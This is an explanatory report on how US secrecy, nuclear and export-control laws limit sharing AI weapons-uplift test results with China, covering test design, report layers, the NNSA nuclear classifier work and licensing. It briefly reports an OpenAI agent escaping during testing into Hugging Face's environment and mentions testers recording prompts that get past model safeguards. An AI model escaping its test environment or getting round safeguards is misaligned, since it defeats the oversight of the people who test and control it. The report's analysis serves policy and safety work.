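# State secrecy and export-control laws that limit the sharing of AI weapons test results between rival states

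## What an AI weapons test produces and why rival states might exchange it

A weapons test of an AI model measures how much the model could help someone make or use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a cyberattack. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and some governments run their own. The test report consists of everything the test produces, from a one-line finding to the questions, transcripts and methods behind it. Parts of a report can themselves be dangerous. A company or government that sends a report abroad may break laws on official secrets, technology exports or data transfers. Most of these laws predate AI weapons tests.

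The difficulty is greatest between the United States and China, which make the world's most powerful models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In 2026 the two governments opened a dialogue on AI risks and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither has promised to share test results. If both wanted to, whether the law would stop them would depend a good deal on which part of a report they wanted to share.

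### How a weapons test works

Testers mostly try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. They begin with a scenario, such as a person with some scientific training and no weapons experience, and work out where that person would get stuck. Then they write questions or practical tasks that stand in for those sticking points. They often use a version of the model without its usual refusals, because refusals would hide what the model can do. In the cheapest tests, they give the model the questions and mark its answers against a key. Cyber testers more often give the model tools and a simulated network to break into. The most expensive design is a trial in which one group of people works with the model, another works with only the internet, and graders compare the results.

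Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, ran a trial of that kind on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had the model averaged 63 percent, each plus or minus 13 points. The uplift was therefore 38 percentage points, or a ratio of about 2.5. To judge whether the model is dangerous, the tester has to compare the uplift with a threshold, the level above which the developer has decided that stronger safeguards are necessary. Competent testers can disagree about where to set that threshold.

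Specialists test the safeguards separately. Using the version of the model that the public will use, with refusals and filters in place, they try to get answers the safeguards should block, and they record the methods that work.

Developers do much of this testing themselves, since they have the model first. They hire contractors, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio or the cybersecurity firm Irregular, for expertise they lack. The main tester in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute. China spreads the work more widely. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published results on cyber, biological and chemical risks in 2025, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of Chinese research institutions, represents the field abroad.

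Who runs the test affects what the report contains. A company can normally check its model's answers only against open literature and its own experts' knowledge. A government tester can ask an intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory whether an answer is right, and the reply may be secret.

### The eight layers of a test report

A test report is easier to handle, legally and practically, as a set of layers than as one document.

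| Layer | What it contains | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| One-line finding | Whether the model gives serious uplift in a given field | Often the public |
| Scores and thresholds | The numerical results, their margins of error, and the level that calls for stronger safeguards | The public, in part |
| Description of the method | The kind of scenario, the number of tasks or participants, the model's tools, the grading rules | The public, in outline |
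| Questions and answer keys | The exact tasks and the correct answers | The tester, sometimes the developer |
| Transcripts | Everything the model wrote during the test, with the prompts | The tester and the developer |
| Ways found past safeguards | Prompts and techniques that made the protected model answer | The developer, at least until it has fixed the weakness |
| Comparisons with secret threat information | An assessment of the results against what intelligence or weapons agencies know | Officials with clearance |
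| Software flaws discovered | Weaknesses in real software that the model found or used | The software's maker, sometimes a government |

The layers do not become steadily more sensitive from top to bottom. Each question in a set may be harmless, while the whole set reveals which steps experts consider hard. The answer key is more sensitive still because it lists the correct answers. The questions also need protection for a reason unrelated to weapons. Once a developer has seen them, it can train its model on them, and the test then no longer measures the model's ability.

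Transcripts are hard to handle because nobody knows in advance what they will contain. A strong model may write something that no one on the project knew, and a lawyer then has to decide the legal status of a passage with no human author. A software flaw found by a model is as useful to an attacker as one found by a person, and the flawed program may well be running in both countries.

Even a one-sentence comparison with secret threat information can affect every layer above it. If a tester concludes that a model is dangerous because its answer matches a secret document, the one-line finding confirms something about the document, so deleting the comparison may not make the finding safe to send. The layers also can't always be separated cleanly, because a good description of a method tends to include a few sample questions.

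### Why rivals might exchange reports

One purpose of exchanging test results is to warn a rival. A government may learn that a model already in circulation, or soon to be, gives attackers real help. A terrorist group or criminal gang could use that model against either country, so both governments have an interest in sharing the warning even if they dislike each other. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina makes a similar case, citing the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors. The scholar calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and recommends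 narrow steps such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation.

A test can also cause the emergency. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lim and Kok describe that July 2026 incident as a hack by an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. If the agents had reached a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether the incident was an accident or an attack.

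A useful warning can be short. The recipient needs to know the model's name, the field of danger, roughly how severe the danger is, and whether anyone can download the model, but does not need the test's answer key. If a cyber test has found a flaw in software both countries use, however, the recipient also needs to know roughly where the flaw is to protect itself.

The other purpose is to check compliance with a shared prohibition. The two governments have no such agreement, but suppose they agreed not to allow the release of any model above a certain level of uplift. A bare finding of "below the threshold" from a rival would be weak evidence, since a government with a failing model has the most reason to report a pass. The other side would want the scores and the method, and would probably want to put its own questions to the model. But if it handed over those questions early, the developer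 could train the model to do badly on them, and if it withheld them, the inspected side could not tell whether the test was fair. Checking compliance therefore puts pressure on governments to disclose the layers they most want to keep secret.

A more modest exchange would leave out results. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published in July 2026, favors trading technical best practices, including on weapons-related misuse, over anything resembling an arms-control treaty. Two governments could do this by describing only their test methods. This would help them interpret each other's later findings, though neither would learn anything about a particular model.

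Exchange matters most for models that outsiders cannot test, such as unreleased models or those that developers keep on their own servers. American testers can examine many Chinese models without a report from Beijing, because the developers publish the models' weights, the numerical files that anyone can download and run. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

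Some Americans want the talks because they might learn about China from them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who described dialogue as "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chu also spoke of understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read these remarks too. The prospect of being studied this way is a fair reason for either government to hesitate, because a report on what a model can do for an attacker also shows how capable the model is. Trust was already low when, on September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their output, which China called "groundless".

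### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. President Trump visited President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and the two leaders agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 20, Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

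Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the first written commitments. The AI passage in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The dialogue's stated task is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange is due by November 2026. The passage also records an agreement to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published almost the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both versions. Neither passage mentions tests or test results.

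China's account of the leaders' conversation adds the aim of jointly preventing AI "misuse and abuse", according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The account does not include a way to achieve this. The Associated Press described the one-page Chinese statement on the summit as light on details (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement".

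Bessent came closest to discussing testing in a speech in New York on November 10, when he said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is an expectation rather than a commitment, and it concerns testing methods, so the two sides could meet it without disclosing any test scores.

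In the same speech, Bessent said either nation could use the incident channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). A bad test result may not qualify, because the September passages do not define "incident" and most people would not use the word for a finding that an unreleased model gives large uplift. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the channel would benefit from agreed classifications of incidents and named points of contact. More basic terms are also unsettled. Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected negotiators to start with terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

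Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither point concerns test reports. The two presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

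None of the published AI passages or statements commits either government to share a test result. The two governments also have no shared prohibition to verify, so the realistic near-term uses of an exchange are warning and comparing methods. Among the proposals that go further, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* calls for a standing dialogue modeled on US-China military maritime talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more doubtful, arguing that unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, backing from the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

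### Three kinds of law

Officials who wanted to send a report would have to satisfy three kinds of law. Secrecy law limits who may know classified information in the United States or state secrets in China, at home as well as abroad. Export-control law limits what may be shared with particular foreigners. Even unclassified information that every engineer in a company knows can require a license before a foreign colleague in the same California building sees it. Governments can apply such controls to AI models as well as documents, as the United States did in its June 2026 license order on Anthropic's models, and China has proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to its export-control catalogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Data-transfer law limits what may leave the country. China requires official clearance before "important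 data", meaning data that could harm national security or the public interest if leaked or misused, goes abroad, even if the data is not a state secret. Permission under one kind of law does not grant permission under another, so an American agency that declassified a transcript would still need to check whether export rules allow a Chinese official to read it.

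## US classified information and nuclear secrets

American secrecy law treats a test of an AI model's nuclear weapons knowledge differently from a biological or cyber test. For most subjects, an executive order sets out what officials may classify, and it covers only information with some tie to the government. An act of Congress covers nuclear weapons information and requires no such tie. A company can usually write and grade its own biology test without secrecy law applying, but doing the same with a serious nuclear test would carry a real legal risk.

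### How a test result becomes classified

President Obama signed Executive Order 13526 in December 2009. It was still the governing order in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. That office, part of the National Archives, oversees classification across the government. The text of the order, in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), allows an official to classify information only if four conditions hold:

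- The official has written authority to classify.
- The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories. One is the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. Another, more relevant to cyber tests, is the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure.
- The official expects unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

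Officials classify information as Confidential if they expect its disclosure to cause damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. If they have significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, they must leave it unclassified. The order also forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, so an agency could not lawfully classify an American model's bad score just because it would embarrass the developer.

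Whether the US government can classify an AI test result depends mostly on its tie to the information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1 for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes several biological weapons tests. In one, experts developed attack scenarios with the model's help and rated its contribution from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. On two long tasks about acquiring a virus, built with SecureBio and two other contractors, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. These results concern weapons of mass destruction, and anyone in Beijing can download them. But if the company did the work for itself and used no government information, the executive order on classification gives officials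 no power to classify the results, even if they think publication is harmful.

If an intelligence agency gives the company a secret list of the steps at which a foreign weapons program failed, and the testers base their questions on those steps, the questions restate classified information in a new form. The order calls this derivative classification. Whoever writes the questions must carry over the original markings, and doesn't need authority to classify information to do so. The answer key needs the same markings. The score probably does too, even if the model, the grading rules and the percentage are identical to those in the company's own test, because it shows how well the model handles the problems that stopped a real program.

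Many real tests will fall between these two cases. If a company runs its own questions and an official then confirms that answer 17 is correct, the government has produced the confirmation but not the answer. Contractors and grantees whose staff originate information they believe requires classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An alarming transcript from a government-funded test could trigger this process. The rules are less clear when a company voluntarily lends its report to a government tester, because the order does not define "control". The agency could classify its own comments, but its claim over the company's original report would be much weaker.

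Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals an association or relationship that the individual items do not, and if that association or relationship itself meets the standards for classification. For example, a government laboratory might pick 40 facts from published biology papers because they match the steps its experts consider hardest. Each fact is public, but the selection, like many sets of test questions, would reveal which steps the government thinks keep an amateur from making a weapon. Classification still requires a tie to the government, so a company that made the same selection using its own judgment could keep it unclassified, however revealing it was.

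This freedom comes with weaker tests, so the reports that are easiest to send abroad are also the least informative about what states can do. In 2025 Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.5 could raise a second-tier state's biological weapons program to the level of a first-tier one. It concluded that the model could not, but was less sure than it wanted to be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model attributes the uncertainty partly to "information access restrictions", which limited the company's understanding of the relevant threat actors.

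The order does make it easier to separate the classified parts of a test report from the rest. Agencies must mark which portions of a document are classified. When only a small portion is classified, they should put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable. A tester who plans for this can write an unclassified main report and put comparisons with secret threat information in a classified addendum. The method fails if the main report's conclusions reveal what the addendum contains.

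### The June 2026 order on classified cyber tests

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and it gave the agencies 60 days to develop the process. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a determination that the NSA director makes after consulting other officials.

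Developers can voluntarily ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold, and can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. That seems to omit earlier work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which took part in biological testing of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

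Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not provide for sharing them with other governments, so the ordinary rules on foreign disclosure apply. Because the government produces these assessments, it can classify them even when the model belongs to a private company. A developer that learned a classified score could not freely publish it in its system card. It could still publish the results of its own cyber tests, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1, so the same model may have both public and secret cyber scores. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities. Biological and chemical tests remain under the general rules, and nuclear tests under much stricter ones.

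### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the definition does not depend on who wrote or owns it, or on a decision to classify it. The Act takes precedence over Executive Order 13526, so the order's rule against classifying information in cases of doubt does not apply to Restricted Data.

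Read literally, the definition covers much of ordinary reactor engineering, but the government declassified most basic nuclear physics and civilian reactor technology decades ago, so a test question from a university textbook is safe. A "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, falls mostly outside the definition. The legal risk comes from questions about how to make a nuclear weapon work or how to produce the material for one.

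The government has occasionally applied the Act to private work. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had assembled from unclassified sources. Others then published similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional. In 2001 the Energy Department declared parts of a laser process for enriching uranium to be Restricted Data, although a private Australian company had developed the process.

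No court is known to have decided whether text written by an AI model can be Restricted Data. The wording of the Act suggests that it can, because the definition depends on content, and a correct weapon design is equally useful whether a person or a model produced it. A developer could reply that a model which recombines public documents has revealed nothing secret. The writer for *The Progressive* made much the same argument, and it did not prevent the injunction. Free speech law might protect a publisher better today, but a company would take a large risk by relying on it. Under the Act, someone who communicates Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage faces up to ten years in prison, and someone who intends either result faces up to life. Sending a transcript to Beijing would closely fit that wording.

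Secrecy also makes a model's answers hard to grade. Company staff without the necessary clearance cannot judge whether an alarming answer is correct, and cleared experts cannot tell them, because confirming a weapon detail discloses it, even if it is already on the internet. Marking an answer wrong can also disclose information, since a grader who rejects one step out of six implies that the other five are correct. A serious nuclear test therefore needs cleared graders, and the government decides who receives a clearance.

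### The nuclear tests with Anthropic

The best-documented example is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal. Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February 2024. By that April, NNSA staff were trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

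Testing the model on NNSA's own premises solved the grading problem, because the agency could ask any question and judge the answers without releasing secrets. Anthropic does not publish the results, and its 2025 system card says that NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", to protect sensitive nuclear information. The developer receives something like the one-line finding of a test report and perhaps a few scores, while the government keeps the questions and the answer key.

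After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic found something more useful they could share, a list of "nuclear risk indicators" described in Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. NNSA compiled the list to help tell conversations about building weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and prepared it at a classification level that let Anthropic's team use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an automatic filter that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

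NNSA and Anthropic then had to check the filter without revealing NNSA's secrets or compromising the privacy of Anthropic's users, so they used artificial data. Starting from example prompts supplied by NNSA, Anthropic generated several hundred test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*), ran them through the filter and sent the results to NNSA. The agency checked whether the labels were right, and the two sides repeated the cycle. In these tests, the filter caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. In real conversations, however, it flagged people who were only discussing the news during a period of tension in the Middle East.

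| Layer | What NNSA and Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|
| Overall results of the nuclear tests | NNSA gave Anthropic high-level metrics; Anthropic did not publish them |
| Risk indicators and example prompts | NNSA gave Anthropic versions that its staff could use |
| Artificial prompts and filter scores | Anthropic gave them to NNSA and published summary figures |
| Classified nuclear information | NNSA kept it |
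| Real user conversations | Anthropic kept them out of the validation set |

An agency with nuclear secrets produced something useful for people without access to those secrets, which is somewhat encouraging for an exchange between governments. But it did so for an American company whose product it wanted to make safer, after a year of joint work, and a rival government could expect less. Even the indicators might interest a rival, since a list of warning signs hints at what American specialists look for.

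The partnership's present state is unclear. Salem (2026) reported in March, in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 has a long section on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear tests. Earlier cards gave no nuclear results either, so this does not prove that the nuclear testing stopped. NNSA is acquiring more computing power for classified work. In June 2026 it announced an Amazon-supported cloud authorized to process Secret-level Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). The cloud will first serve the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a program for using AI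 in science.

### Unclassified help for foreign nuclear programs

An answer about nuclear technology can be illegal to send even if it contains no Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act also forbids people under American jurisdiction to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorization. The Energy Department implements this ban through Part 810 of its regulations, which covers assistance to foreign nuclear programs, even for civilian purposes. Assistance includes technical data, training and advice on subjects such as enrichment, reactors and the reprocessing of spent fuel.

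The rules authorize in advance most such transfers to a list of favored countries. China is not on the list, so transfers there need specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary must find that the activity will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States", obtain the State Department's agreement, and consult the Defense and Commerce Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Part 810 exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research.

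Part 810 should not stop a warning that a certain model gives serious help with uranium enrichment, because the warning transfers no enrichment technology. A transcript may need authorization if it contains correct, detailed and unpublished advice from the model on running centrifuges. That China already enriches uranium and has nuclear weapons doesn't remove the need for authorization, though the Secretary could consider it when deciding whether the transfer would do any harm. The sender's main difficulty is showing that the advice is public. A model doesn't reliably record where it learned something, so somebody has to find the same content in open sources, passage by passage.

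### Who can approve disclosure to a foreign government

The Internal Security Act of 1950 makes it a crime for a US official to knowingly give classified information to a representative of a foreign government, unless the president or the head of the official's agency has specifically authorized it. The agency head's permission may not be enough if the information came from another agency. Under Executive Order 13526, if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote a report that drew on a CIA assessment, the center could share the CIA's information only with the CIA's consent, at the president's direction, or under a law or directive that allowed it.

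The test depends on the kind of information:

| Information in the report | Who decides | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Classified military information | The Defense Department and the military services; an interagency committee for exceptions | Five conditions in the National Disclosure Policy |
| Classified intelligence | Designated officials in the intelligence agencies, under rules from the Director of National Intelligence | A benefit to the United States that justifies the risk to sources and methods |
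| Restricted Data | The president, under a formal agreement that goes to Congress | Purposes listed in the Atomic Energy Act, and no unreasonable risk to defense and security |
| Unclassified nuclear technology under Part 810 | The Secretary of Energy, with the State Department's agreement | Not inimical to US interests |

The National Disclosure Policy is the most developed of these tests. Disclosure must be consistent with American foreign policy toward the recipient and with American military security. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does. The benefit to the United States must at least equal the value of the information, and officials may disclose only what the purpose requires. A short warning about a dangerous model could meet these last two conditions. The protection condition is harder to meet when the recipient is China, because the United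 States keeps many of these secrets mainly from China. The United States usually relies on a written security agreement to satisfy that condition, and it has none with China.

Still, a determined president could override most of these restrictions, because the disclosure policy rests on a presidential directive and the classification system on an executive order. When there is an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland, the order's emergency clause also lets an agency head disclose classified information to people who are not normally eligible to receive it. The clause does not mention foreign officials, but its wording ("individual or individuals") does not exclude them. Information disclosed this way stays classified.

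Acts of Congress are more restrictive. The Atomic Energy Act permits exchanges of weapon design data only with countries that make substantial contributions to mutual defense, in practice close allies, though a later amendment allows narrower exchanges for purposes such as verifying a treaty. Since 1999 another statute has barred the Secretary of Defense from authorizing exchanges with the Chinese military that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to certain subjects, including capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction and the release of classified information. A president could still send Beijing a classified biological finding through civilian officials, but could not send the answer key to an AI test on nuclear weapons unless the government first declassified it or Congress changed the law.

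Secrecy law would also affect the reports China sent back. If Beijing supplied a test result in confidence, Executive Order 13526 would treat it as foreign government information, presume that unauthorized disclosure would damage national security, and require at least as much protection as China does. An American developer might then be unable to learn what Chinese testers had found in its model. The order does allow lighter handling, including access for people without clearances, when that would meet China's requirements, so American officials would do well to settle how the reports will be handled before the first one arrives.

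## US controls on dual-use technology

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) may require a license to send even an unclassified report on a biological or chemical test to China. The EAR cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. They apply to government agencies as well as companies, so the Center for AI Standards and Innovation might need permission from BIS to send its reports abroad, even though it is also a Commerce Department office.

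Suppose an American developer has tested whether its model can help someone produce Nipah virus, which causes a rare and often fatal disease, and wants to send the results to a civilian agency in Beijing. The results include a score, a description of the method, a set of questions with an answer key, and several hundred pages of transcripts. The developer can almost certainly send the score without a license, but it probably needs one for parts of the transcripts.

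### What counts as technology

The EAR control information only if it is "technology". The August 2026 text of BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines technology as "information necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use,'" or upkeep of an item. The information can take any form, including a drawing or a conversation. Other information is "not subject to the EAR", according to a note in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

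A score of 0.81 does not meet this definition, because it is neither needed nor sufficient to grow the virus. The developer could therefore send the score to Beijing even if it had never published it. The same applies to the threshold and, in most cases, to a general description of the method. A weapons scientist might find it useful to learn which stages of the work the model failed at, but the definition requires information to be "necessary", which is narrower than "useful". The EAR also have no express equivalent of the classification rule on collections of harmless facts.

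By contrast, a transcript in which the model correctly explains how to produce the virus contains information necessary for production, even though a model wrote it. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) concludes that sharing such output with a foreign colleague may require a license. A wrong explanation is presumably not necessary for production, so an expert has to grade the answers before a lawyer can classify them.

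The model itself is also an item under the EAR. The regulations define "production" to include testing, so a detailed test procedure might count as technology for producing the model. This probably matters little in practice, because the control list appears to have no general entry for methods of testing AI models.

### The control-list entries

Technology usually needs a license for export to China only if an entry on the Commerce Control List covers it. Other technology, known as EAR99, generally doesn't need one. The main exception is when the recipient is on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which even EAR99 exports often need a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences to that list in 2021 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2025, so an American sender needs to check who will receive the test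 results.

The entry to check for most biological and chemical tests is 1E001 in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text as of August 2026. It covers technology for the "development" or "production" of items in many other entries. Related technology entries are narrower.

| What a transcript explains | Entry for the item | Entry for the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Making a listed virus, bacterium, fungus or toxin | 1C351 | 1E001 |
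| Making a listed genetic element or modified organism | 1C353 | 1E001 |
| Making a listed plant pathogen | 1C354 | 1E001 |
| Making a listed precursor, a chemical used to produce chemical weapons | 1C350 | 1E001 |
| Designing a plant to make listed precursors | 1C350 | 1E350 |
| Disposing of any of these materials | As above | 1E351 |
| Making phosgene, hydrogen cyanide or cyanogen chloride | 1C355 | 1E355 |

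Entry 1C351 lists 59 viruses or groups of viruses, from smallpox to viruses that infect sheep and goats, along with 22 kinds of bacteria, 22 kinds of toxin and two fungi. The list includes Nipah virus, so entry 1E001 covers information on how to produce it.

The General Technology Note, which governs how to read these entries, however, limits the control to "required" technology. BIS defines this as the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". In its example, a product needs a license only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. If three manufacturing techniques get a company to 399 MHz and two more take it past 400 MHz, only the last two are "required". The same logic applies to viruses, although they have no comparable numerical threshold. General methods of growing cells, which thousands of laboratories use for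 harmless work, resemble the first three techniques, while a step peculiar to producing Nipah virus resembles the last two. A 300-page transcript might contain two controlled paragraphs, and the developer could send the rest if it had someone able to identify them.

Testers can reduce the problem by asking a model to engineer harmless organisms as a stand-in for dangerous ones, as in the tests Bloomfield and colleagues describe. A transcript about a harmless organism would usually be EAR99. But under the General Technology Note, "required" technology stays controlled even when it also applies to a less controlled product. If the model invented a technique peculiarly responsible for making a listed virus, the transcript would still be controlled even if the model demonstrated the technique on a harmless virus.

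The entries also correspond only loosely to danger. Entry 1E001 covers development and production, so it does not cover advice on how to buy or spread an agent, although the EAR's rules on weapons end uses or the State Department's rules on military items might. Entry 1E355 requires a license for technology to make phosgene, a chemical weapon used in the First World War, only when the destination is outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, with exceptions for Israel and Taiwan. China is a party to the convention, so the list would require a license to send China a transcript on making a chemical-weapon precursor such as thionyl chloride, but not to send one on making phosgene.

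### Published information and fundamental research

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to published technology. Technology counts as published if it is unclassified and has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on a public website, in an open library or at a conference open to the interested public.

A confidential report fails this test because the public can't get it, and the recipient has usually promised not to pass it on. Bloomfield and colleagues reach the same conclusion about companies' confidential test results. A developer may therefore need a license to send secret instructions to a single ministry, even though the same instructions would need none if anyone could read them online. Publishing the instructions would avoid the license requirement, but it would be worse than sharing them with one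 ministry.

If the model repeated a journal article, the passage is already public, but the developer has to find the article, as it would for advice on nuclear technology. Some passages will have no single source. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model trained only on public data can combine facts into something new, which may be controlled information. Testers are looking for that ability, so the most alarming passages are the least likely to count as published.

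BIS also treats a manuscript as published when its writers send it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, including foreign ones, intending it to become public if accepted. American and Chinese scientists could use this provision to exchange drafts of a joint paper on test methods, but not an annex that they meant to keep private.

The exclusion for fundamental research covers technology that arises from research and is intended for publication. It applies only if the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". A university team that tests a downloadable model and plans to publish everything would qualify. A developer testing its own unreleased model mostly would not, since it treats the transcripts as confidential from the start. Once a company decides to withhold technology from its research results, that technology becomes subject to the EAR.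 A developer may therefore publish most of a study freely but need a license for the part it withheld as dangerous.

Research by government scientists can still count as intended for publication while their agency reviews it before release. If the government funds outside research and attaches specific national security controls, such as a right to forbid publication, the exclusion applies only after the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish.

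US export rules have a separate exclusion for work on technical standards. It covers EAR99 technology and a few other low-level categories, provided the standard is or will be public. Two governments could use it to develop a joint standard for running an uplift trial, but not to share an answer key containing Nipah production steps, which are controlled under 1E001.

### Applying for a license to send results to China

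For most of the biological and chemical technology under 1E001, BIS's *Control Policy*, in the text of January 2026, requires a license for every destination "except countries in Country Group A:3". Those are the members of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons. China is not a member. The developer in the example therefore has a report that looks like this:

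| Layer of the Nipah report | Position under the EAR | License for a civilian agency in China |
|---|---|---|
| One-line finding, scores and thresholds | Not technology | No |
| Description of the method | Not technology, or EAR99 | Usually no |
| Questions | Technology only if they state production steps | Only for unpublished steps under 1E001 |
| Answer key | Technology where it explains production | Yes, for unpublished answers under 1E001 |
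| Transcripts | A mixture | Yes, for correct, unpublished passages under 1E001 |
| Ways found past safeguards | Concerns operating the model, not producing the virus | Usually no, unless they contain production steps |

BIS reviews each application to decide whether the export "would make a material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons, and must refuse it if so. The factors it considers include the purpose of the export, the recipient's reliability and ability to keep the item secure, the importing country's weapons capabilities and record on nonproliferation, and any assurances that country gives. The Shield, an interagency group chaired by the State Department, also reviews most of these applications.

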